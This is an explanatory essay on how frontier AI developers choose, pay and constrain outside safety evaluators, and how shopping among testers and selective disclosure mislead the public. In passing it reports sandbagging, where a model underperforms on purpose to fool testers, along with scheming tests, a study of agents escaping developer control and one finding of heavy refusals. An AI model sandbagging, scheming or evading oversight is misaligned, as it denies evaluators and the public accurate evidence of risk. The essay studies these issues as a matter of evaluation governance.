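# How AI developers choose outside safety evaluators and what they let them publish

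## Who tests frontier models from outside and how a test is arranged

In a third-party safety evaluation, an organisation outside an AI company, called an outside evaluator, tests the company's models or safety practices. These evaluations focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that train them are called developers. The developer usually picks the evaluator, sets the terms of the test and reviews the findings before anyone else reads them, so it partly controls what the public learns about the dangers of a model it sells.

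In spring 2024, developers still seldom let outsiders test a model before release. METR, a nonprofit that had tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, described this work in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* as informal pilots rather than audits. By August 2026, outside groups had published at least 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, according to *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center.

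### What a safety evaluation measures

Most safety evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour or weak safeguards. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and what it could do alone over many steps with little human oversight. A test for misaligned behaviour measures tendencies rather than skills, for instance whether a model deceives the people it works for. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the model's trained refusals and the filters around it.

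*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the testing methods of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The cheapest method is a set of questions that software grades automatically. Agent tests give the model tools and a task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get harmful help from the model. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

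In all of these, a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough to bring it out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out the most a model can do. It includes better prompts, added tools, extra computing, further training on the kind of task being tested, and ways around the model's refusals. UK AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker might. How far a reassuring result can be trusted therefore depends largely on how much time and access the tester had, and the developer controls both.

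### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers test their own models, often extensively, and know them better than any outsider does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to have outsiders test them as well. A company's staff may fail to foresee how its systems will cause harm, partly because close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. The company also has a motive to find its product safe, because it competes on speed and market position, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

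Many of the people who argue for outside testing work for evaluators and would gain from more of it. But some evidence supports them. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed before release.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also sees value in outside assessments "where appropriate" and lists three purposes for them. Confirmation means checking the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its methods or its reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods that the outsider chooses. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

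OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, outside reviewers examined how the company had estimated the worst that a malicious user could train the model to do, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. Several organisations ran tests of their own design on GPT-5. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice.

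The Frontier Model Forum's distinction matters because a statement that "external experts" tested a model can refer to a thorough independent test or to a few hired specialists filling in a survey. Experts who supplement the developer's staff do valuable work, but the Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims than about adding specialised tests and capacity.

### The evaluators

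METR is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Why donate?* lists a pilot study it ran on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds tools for examining model behaviour and runs evaluations.

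Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend. It began under a nonprofit sponsor but later announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that a separate team would build safety products for sale (Apollo Research, 2026). Other commercial evaluators include Irregular, a security firm that assessed GPT-5, and EquiStamp. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), EquiStamp's head described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, which would require the firm to buy secret software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

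The two most prominent government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested models since its founding in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Its June 2025 mandate is to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and attackers that is mostly unavailable to private groups.

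The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, including METR and Transluce. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) disputes the members' independence, objecting that many of them share funders and former staff with the AI industry. METR's policy on money does not address this objection, because an evaluator can refuse every payment from the developer it tests and still have these ties.

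### From invitation to publication

A commissioned test begins when the developer selects an evaluator, who can decline. Apart from a few new legal duties, developers don't have to invite anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is nearly true of unreleased models, but anyone with an account can test a released one. Testers who want early access therefore depend on developers, and as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side."

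The developer and evaluator then sign a contract with a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. These define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator bound by such a clause could not publish its contract to show readers how much freedom it had.

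The developer then decides on the evaluator's access level, which can range from ordinary queries to the model's internals, training records and staff. For a test before release, it supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are meant to be public or ready for release. For tests it judged to need more, it has provided versions without safety training and let some evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues.

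The length of a test depends mainly on the developer's release date, though the evaluator normally chooses its own methods within that time. UK AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The institute warned that these tests had low accuracy and gave little confidence that they had found the model's limits. Tests with hand-crafted elicitation would take one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming would take several weeks. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. By UK AISI's estimates, that is enough time for little more than automated tests.

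Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months. Outside testers may never see a model that the developer uses itself but has not released. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer and see more than an external tester would. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

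After testing, the evaluator sends the developer a private report of its findings. Some tests are designed to end there. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The pilot was a trial of the method, so the lack of a published score does not indicate suppression.

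The developer decides what to do about the findings, and outsiders can seldom see what it does. The Belfer Center study looked at 179 published findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Companies may well have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the figure measures public accountability better than safety.

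An evaluator that wants to publish must usually go through publication review, in which the developer reads the report before release and can request changes or approve it. The developer may also ask for redaction, the removal of specific material, and the published text may or may not show where material was removed. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpt is broader, since it requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and does not list the grounds on which the company may withhold it.

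The findings can then reach the public in two ways. The developer may summarise them in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. The developer chooses the summary's wording and length, and Brundage and colleagues note that it sometimes does not name the evaluator. The evaluator may also publish a separate report under its own name, as METR did for GPT-5 and Apollo Research did for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI reviewed both reports before they were published.

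### Evaluation shopping and selective disclosure

This arrangement leaves room for two kinds of abuse. One is evaluation shopping, which means choosing, keeping or dropping evaluators according to how favourable their findings are or are expected to be. Suppose a developer called Northfield hires two firms to test a new model's hacking skills. One firm builds good tools around the model and reports that it broke into a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten. The other uses a plainer setup and reports one in ten. For its next model, Northfield hires only the second firm because it liked the lower number. Neither firm has lied or distorted its methods, but the public will now see only the weaker test's results.

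Selective disclosure is publishing some test results and withholding others in a way that makes the published set unrepresentative. Suppose Northfield commissions five tests of one model. Four go well, but in the fifth the model hides its mistakes from users in a third of the trials. If the system card accurately describes the four good results and omits the fifth, readers can get a false picture of the model even though every sentence in the card is true.

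Both definitions depend on reasons or proportion, which are hard to see from outside. A developer may drop an evaluator because its security was poor, or leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. Neither is an abuse, but both can look just like one in a system card.

Two other problems produce misleading or conflicting results without any such choice by the developer. One is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. This can fool the developer as well as the evaluator. The developer's decisions about access still affect the odds of catching it, because some cases may show only in the chain of thought, as OpenAI notes.

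Evaluators can also disagree honestly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Competent evaluators can therefore study the same model and reach different conclusions. Such a split is not in itself evidence that a developer chose an evaluator to get a favorable conclusion, but it does give developers an opportunity to do so. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks developers to bring in several evaluators and to let them tell the public where their conclusions differ.

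## How choosing testers and withholding results mislead the reader

A clean safety report is evidence that a model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on what the developer would have published if the test had gone badly.

Suppose that 20 percent of new models are dangerous in a way that a test can reveal. An evaluator flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but other plausible figures produce the same pattern.

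Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous. To apply it, divide the share of models that are dangerous and get a clean report by the share of all models that get one:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 5%

Counting models gives the same answer. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the evaluator mistakenly clears 40 of them, along with 720 of the 800 safe ones. So 40 of the 760 cleared models are dangerous, or about 5 percent. A reader who began by thinking a model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous now has good reason to worry less, provided that the developer had to publish the report whatever it contained.

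### Three evaluators and one published report

Now suppose that the developer hires three evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of each other, and may publish any one clean report without the others. The chance that all three catch a dangerous model is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the other 49 percent of dangerous models get at least one clean report. Nearly every safe model does too. Out of 1,000 models, about 98 dangerous and 799 safe ones now have a clean report, so the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is about 11 percent. That is double the risk in the first example, even though the text of the report can be identical. With ten evaluators, the chance would be 18 percent, and a clean report would be almost worthless.

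If the developer must publish all three reports and all three are clean, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.3 percent. Fewer than two of the 200 dangerous models would get clean reports from all three evaluators. The table shows every possible result for 1,000 models.

| What the three evaluators found | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean reports | 1.6 | 583.2 | 0.3% |
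| Two clean, one flag | 19.2 | 194.4 | 9% |
| One clean, two flags | 76.8 | 21.6 | 78% |
| Three flags | 102.4 | 0.8 | 99% |

A developer that needs only one clean report can publish it in any of the first three cases, and the reader can't tell which case it is. The 11 percent is an average over all three cases. Two of the three evaluators had flagged most of the dangerous models that pass.

How much this misleads readers depends on what they know. A reader who has never heard of the other two evaluators will treat the report as an ordinary one and estimate the risk at 5 percent, half the true figure. A reader who knows how the developer chose the report can correct for that and estimate 11 percent. This estimate is right on average, but the reader still can't tell a model that all three evaluators cleared from one that two of them flagged.

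The calculation also assumes that the evaluators err independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by shopping around, but three clean reports would be no more reassuring than one, and the risk would be 5 percent either way. Real evaluators probably fall somewhere in between. They may work under the same deadline with the same limited access, and a model that sandbags could fool all of them. Suppose that no evaluator can detect ten of the 200 dangerous models, but each still catches 80 percent of the 200 overall. Three clean reports then leave a risk of 1.8 percent, more than six times the earlier figure. Shared blind spots matter much less when the developer publishes a single hand-picked report, because the risk is still about 10 percent.

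### Why hiding a bad result ought to fail

Economists have a well-known argument that a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers will assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a merchant who sells closed boxes of up to 100 apples. The merchant knows how many apples are in each box and may keep quiet about the number, but can't lie. If a box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a merchant with even three apples would have written "at least three". The buyer likewise takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Since buyers will pay only for the worst box that fits the label, the merchant does best to state the true number.

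Economists call this process unravelling. The merchant with the fullest box has the most to gain from a label. Once that merchant adds one, buyers expect the unlabelled boxes to hold less on average, so the merchant with the next-fullest box has a reason to add a label, and so on down to the empty box. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never come back.

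In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Under this argument, a developer gains nothing by withholding a report that readers know exists. Suppose readers know that one evaluator tested the model, and the developer publishes nothing. They can infer that the evaluator flagged the model, because the developer would have published a clean report. In the invented figures, evaluators flag 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones out of every 1,000, so a flagged model has a 67 percent chance of being dangerous. Readers would have reached the same figure if the developer had published the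 flag. Now suppose readers know that three evaluators reported and that the developer was free to publish all three reports. If it publishes only one clean report, readers can infer that the other two evaluators flagged the model, which puts the chance of danger at 78 percent.

Readers judge a developer less harshly if it has a good excuse for publishing only one report. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then presents the best ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. If readers accept that a system card had room for only one of three reports, they learn nothing about the other two from their absence, and the estimate returns to 11 percent.

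Grossman concluded that disclosure laws are unnecessary when disclosure costs nothing, but he urged "extreme caution" in applying this result because it fails when disclosure is costly. He also saw a case for disclosure laws where a product, such as a house, could have so many different faults that buyers don't know what to ask about. A frontier model resembles a house in this way, since few readers of a system card could list the dangers that somebody should have tested for.

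### Why silence often works anyway

In Milgrom's game, the buyer can in effect check a salesman's claim to have reported everything. Milgrom noted that one could drop this assumption by making the amount of data uncertain, but he did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, even when publishing them would move the share price without hurting the business. They should publish if the unravelling argument holds. Dye's explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

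A developer can do the same if readers are unsure whether anyone tested its model. Suppose that developers have half of all models tested, and that dangerous and safe models are equally likely to be tested. Out of 1,000 models, 500 go untested, and 100 of those are dangerous. Evaluators flag 120 of the tested models, 80 of which are dangerous, and the developers withhold those reports. Readers see no report on 620 models, of which 180 are dangerous. They can therefore infer only a 29 percent chance that a model without a report is dangerous, rather than the 67 percent they would infer if they knew it had been tested.

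This gives a developer with a bad result a strong reason to withhold it. Withholding also harms developers that ran no test, because readers now put their models at 29 percent instead of 20.

Even slight doubt about whether a test took place helps a developer that stays silent. If readers think it 90 percent likely that a test took place, silence implies a 52 percent chance of danger. If they think it 80 percent likely, the chance falls to 43 percent. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information.

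A public record that a test took place is therefore useful to readers even if the result stays secret. In the example, such a record would divide the 620 silent cases into 500 untested models with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and 120 tested ones with a 67 percent chance. Developers would also have less reason to withhold results, because silence after a known test would look as bad as a published flag.

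One complication is that publishing a report might reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon, so a developer's silence doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator flagged a problem. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds that managers disclose only sufficiently good news both when disclosure is costly and when investors doubt that the manager knows anything. A developer could avoid much of the risk by publishing the evaluator's verdict without the method, and one that refuses to do even that deserves more suspicion.

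A developer might also avoid the test. Matthews and Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose can lead to this, because a seller who would rather keep buyers uninformed can choose not to find out. In the example, a developer that skips the test stays at 20 percent, while one that takes it ends up at either 5 or 67 percent. A developer that fears the higher figure more than it values the lower one will skip the test if nobody requires it. A public record therefore works best where readers or regulators already expect developers to test.

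### Shopping among honest raters

Economists have studied shopping most closely in the credit rating industry. A company that wants to sell a bond or a similar asset pays an agency to grade how likely buyers are to get their money back. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) examined what happens when the company can see several ratings and publish only the best. In their theory, the published ratings are too high even though no agency is biased.

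When an issuer publishes only the better of two scores, the bias grows with the disagreement between the agencies. Suppose an asset deserves a score of 50, and each of two agencies independently gives it 40 or 60 with equal probability. Each agency is right on average, but the issuer will show investors a 60 three times out of four, so the average published score is 55. If the agencies' scores were 49 or 51, the same practice would raise the average by only half a point.

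Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the ratings inflation before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain the later inflation, but the assets had become more complex. Agencies tend to give a simple asset similar ratings, so an issuer gains little by shopping for the best one. Their ratings of a complex asset can differ widely. Frontier models seem closer to the complex assets because, as Cotra points out, nobody has a settled method for measuring some of the most serious risks.

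Ratings shopping can do harm even when investors understand it perfectly. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models a market with two honest rating agencies and investors who reason correctly. If investors can see which agencies the issuer has approached, unravelling forces the issuer to publish every rating it bought. If they can't, a single published rating is ambiguous, because the issuer may have bought only one or may have bought two and hidden the worse. Investors mark down the asset accordingly. They pay the right price on average but misprice individual assets, so some projects get money that they would have been denied if every rating had been published. These investors are in the same position as the reader who correctly estimates 11 percent but can't tell which models two evaluators flagged.

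Sangiorgi and Spatt also found that this secrecy leaves issuers worse off. Issuers can't credibly promise not to shop for ratings, so they pay for extra ones, and the agencies collect the fees. If AI evaluation works the same way, an honest developer would gain from a public record of the evaluators it had hired, while commercial evaluators might have less reason to press for such a record.

### How the hope of repeat work bends a finding

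So far the evaluators have been honest, and only the developer has done any selecting. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow the agency to shade its rating as well. An issuer sees the agency's proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns nothing by proposing one. It does, however, risk its reputation by giving a good rating to a bad asset, because investors who discover this after a default will ignore the agency in future. An agency that knows the asset is bad will therefore inflate the rating if

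fee > chance of exposure × future profits lost

If an agency can earn a $100,000 fee by inflating a rating but would lose $1 million in future profits if exposed, it does better to inflate when the chance of exposure is 5 percent and to be honest when it is 20 percent. The temptation may be greater in AI safety, since a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed might never cause visible harm, or might cause harm that no one could trace to the test.

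In Bolton and colleagues' theory of credit ratings, some investors allow for the rating agency's motives, while others take ratings at face value. If enough investors are trusting, one honest agency serves the market better than two honest competitors, because the second gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating. Two agencies are better if the issuer must buy and publish both ratings, since investors then get all the available information. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks developers to hire several evaluators. If Bolton and colleagues are right, a developer that does so but keeps the evaluators' disagreements secret could leave the public worse informed than if it had hired only one.

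In this theory, paying the agency in advance, whatever rating it gives, removes its incentive to inflate. The issuer could still hide a rating it had paid for, so Bolton and colleagues would also make disclosure compulsory. They would add oversight of the agencies' methods too, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully.

Even an evaluator paid in advance may want the next contract. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings could bring back the incentive that advance payment removes, although they did not model this. They do show that a rating agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it more business. An evaluator that refuses all payment can face a similar incentive, since it still needs access to the developer's next model.

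An evaluator who hopes to be hired again can be lenient without the developer asking. Safety tests involve many judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying an attack that isn't working, whether a partial success counts, and how strongly to word the summary. The evaluator can settle each of these in the developer's favour and sincerely believe that each decision was reasonable. Suppose this lowers the evaluator's chance of flagging a dangerous model from 80 to 60 percent, and of flagging a safe one from 10 to 5 percent. A single clean report then leaves a 9.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, nearly as high as when a developer picks one report from three strict evaluators. Requiring developers to publish every report would not help, because the reports themselves would be lenient.

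A developer can get a similar result even if no evaluator ever softens a finding. If it starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, with the error rates just given, and stops using anyone who flags a model, the lenient ones are a little more likely to remain after each round. On average, about 62 percent of the remaining evaluators will be lenient after five models, and about 73 percent after ten. Researchers have studied how strong such effects are in auditing, credit rating and drug trials.

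## Choosing and paying the evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a young field in which few organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, so a developer has few outside evaluators to choose from. Expertise narrows the choice first, since the Forum wants people who understand both how AI models work and the danger in question, such as a security specialist for hacking or a biologist for biological weapons. Where the danger involves classified knowledge, often only a government institute can do the testing.

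Security also narrows the choice of evaluators, because a developer that shares an unreleased model risks a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. The system is mainly meant to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but also limits what a disloyal employee could reveal. A small university group would struggle to build such a system for a single test, while an established evaluator can use the same one for every client.

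Existing relationships help too. METR's early pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI gave both sides experience that a newcomer lacks. Finally, the evaluator has to accept the developer's terms. A developer may never invite an evaluator that insists on publishing without approval, and the public won't hear that it was passed over.

These criteria are sensible, but a developer can also use each one as an excuse for dropping a strict evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators design their tests differently and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The developer can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that it preferred another evaluator's methods.

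### Four ways to pay for a test

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator a direct fee. The main advantage is that funding grows with the amount of testing developers want. The drawback, which Bolton and colleagues identified in credit ratings, is that the evaluator hopes to be hired again.

Some evaluators refuse fees but accept free computing, which METR uses for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers keep this free access open even when no evaluation is under way. A developer that withdrew it would set back much more than one evaluation. Still, free computing can't pay salaries, so staff have less to gain personally from it than from a fee.

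Philanthropic grants let evaluators work without payment from the developer, but the donors may have interests of their own. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. An evaluator will probably know if a donor owns shares in a developer, even if the donor never mentions them.

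Grants are also hard to rely on. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because METR competes for staff with AI companies whose pay has soared. An evaluator that can't match that pay may lose its best people to the companies it tests.

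Public money is the fourth source. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. A government doesn't depend on developers for contracts, but it may want their investment or their help with national security. It can also change its mind about whether the work matters. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that in September 2026 the White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself.

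Many evaluators combine these sources, so readers learn little from a label such as "nonprofit" or "independently funded". Knowing what the evaluator would lose if it displeased the developer is more useful, but readers can't work that out without first knowing who pays the evaluator.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known case of late disclosure involved a test of mathematics rather than safety. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent.

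Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the internet forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about that support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

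In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the benchmark.

The secrecy did harm anyway. In December, readers had no reason to ask how OpenAI had used its access, and the mathematicians couldn't consider the funding when deciding whether to contribute. Epoch could have taken the same money and avoided most of the criticism if it had been free to name the funder from the start.

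### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic disclosed who was paying when it announced a much larger arrangement on September 18, 2026, under which the consulting company Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will have about as much access as an employee, and will try to provoke harmful behaviour from models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and test safeguards.

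*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's work. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (Reuters, 2026) described these sums as commitments, but Anthropic wrote "expect". The figure covers capacity in general, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate its models. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators, much as OpenAI has chosen four embedded assessors.

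The best argument for the agreement is its scale. A billion dollars over five years is about $17 million a month, which is as much as METR's entire grant from the Audacious Project, the philanthropic programme that gave METR its first large-scale funding, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. A consulting company can also recruit and reassign staff faster than a nonprofit that has to raise the money first. Anthropic adds that Accenture knows how businesses use AI.

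Accenture's size might also protect its independence. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, it would average less than 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue. Accenture would not go bankrupt after offending Anthropic, as a small evaluator might after offending its main client. It also has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients. Accenture's size is less reassuring within Faculty, though, because Faculty's managers may depend on the contract far more than their parent company does.

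The main argument against the agreement is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership to bring its Claude models into large companies. The two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program* reports that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Stanciuc notes is the tool's largest deployment.

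Accenture makes money by persuading clients to adopt the models that Faculty will test. Suppose Faculty discovers that a new Claude model hides its mistakes when it writes software. Publishing the finding would embarrass both Anthropic and the Accenture consultants who had just installed the model at a bank. Accenture would have this conflict even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic, to its credit, said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Developers could create a pool without waiting for a law. In a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pool their money, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, would provide the first instalment. But a pool would solve only half of the problem. Anthropic would also have to choose an evaluator that doesn't sell its models, or Accenture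 would have to separate Faculty from the people who do.

### The ties of nonprofit evaluators

Nonprofits usually have no such sales to protect, but critics say they are too close to the industry in other ways. Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Bak-Coleman says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

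Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked for a research centre and a philanthropy that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism, and now heads the Forum member Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the AI companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were a group called "Cleaner Futures", and whether putting a charity between them would be enough to remove the companies' influence.

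Curi reported similar complaints about METR, which had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left for METR. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios they consider existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies.

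METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials argued more broadly that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judge what a model can do. Barnes had said that METR needs staff who might otherwise work for a developer, because developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience might be unable to find the flaw in a developer's argument.

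Evaluators can still limit the conflicts they can't avoid. METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. Under the policy, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has also become stricter about donations. When Barnes wrote, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts none from employees of frontier companies. The policy's weak point is that METR applies the test to itself. AEF-1, the Forum's standard, also has gaps in its rules on conflicts.

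Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but doesn't identify any finding that a connection changed. The map is enough to raise a question about public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main point, but it doesn't show that the reports are wrong. It is also unclear which way the connections would bias a report. Friends at a developer might make an evaluator more lenient, and donors who fear a catastrophe might make it more alarmed, but these pressures won't cancel out neatly.

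A shared outlook may affect which dangers an evaluator studies more than what it finds. METR openly concentrates on whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. A developer that hires only METR will learn a lot about that risk and much less about, say, whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users. Commercial evaluators can bring a different outlook. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to Axios that many evaluations fail to measure how often models introduce security flaws into software. But contractors have clients of their own, so replacing nonprofits with contractors would only change which ties evaluators have.

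### Testing by rival developers

Rival developers have the expertise, staff and computing power to evaluate each other's models, and they have little reason to protect a competitor's reputation. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, but that OpenAI's own models gave more wrong answers.

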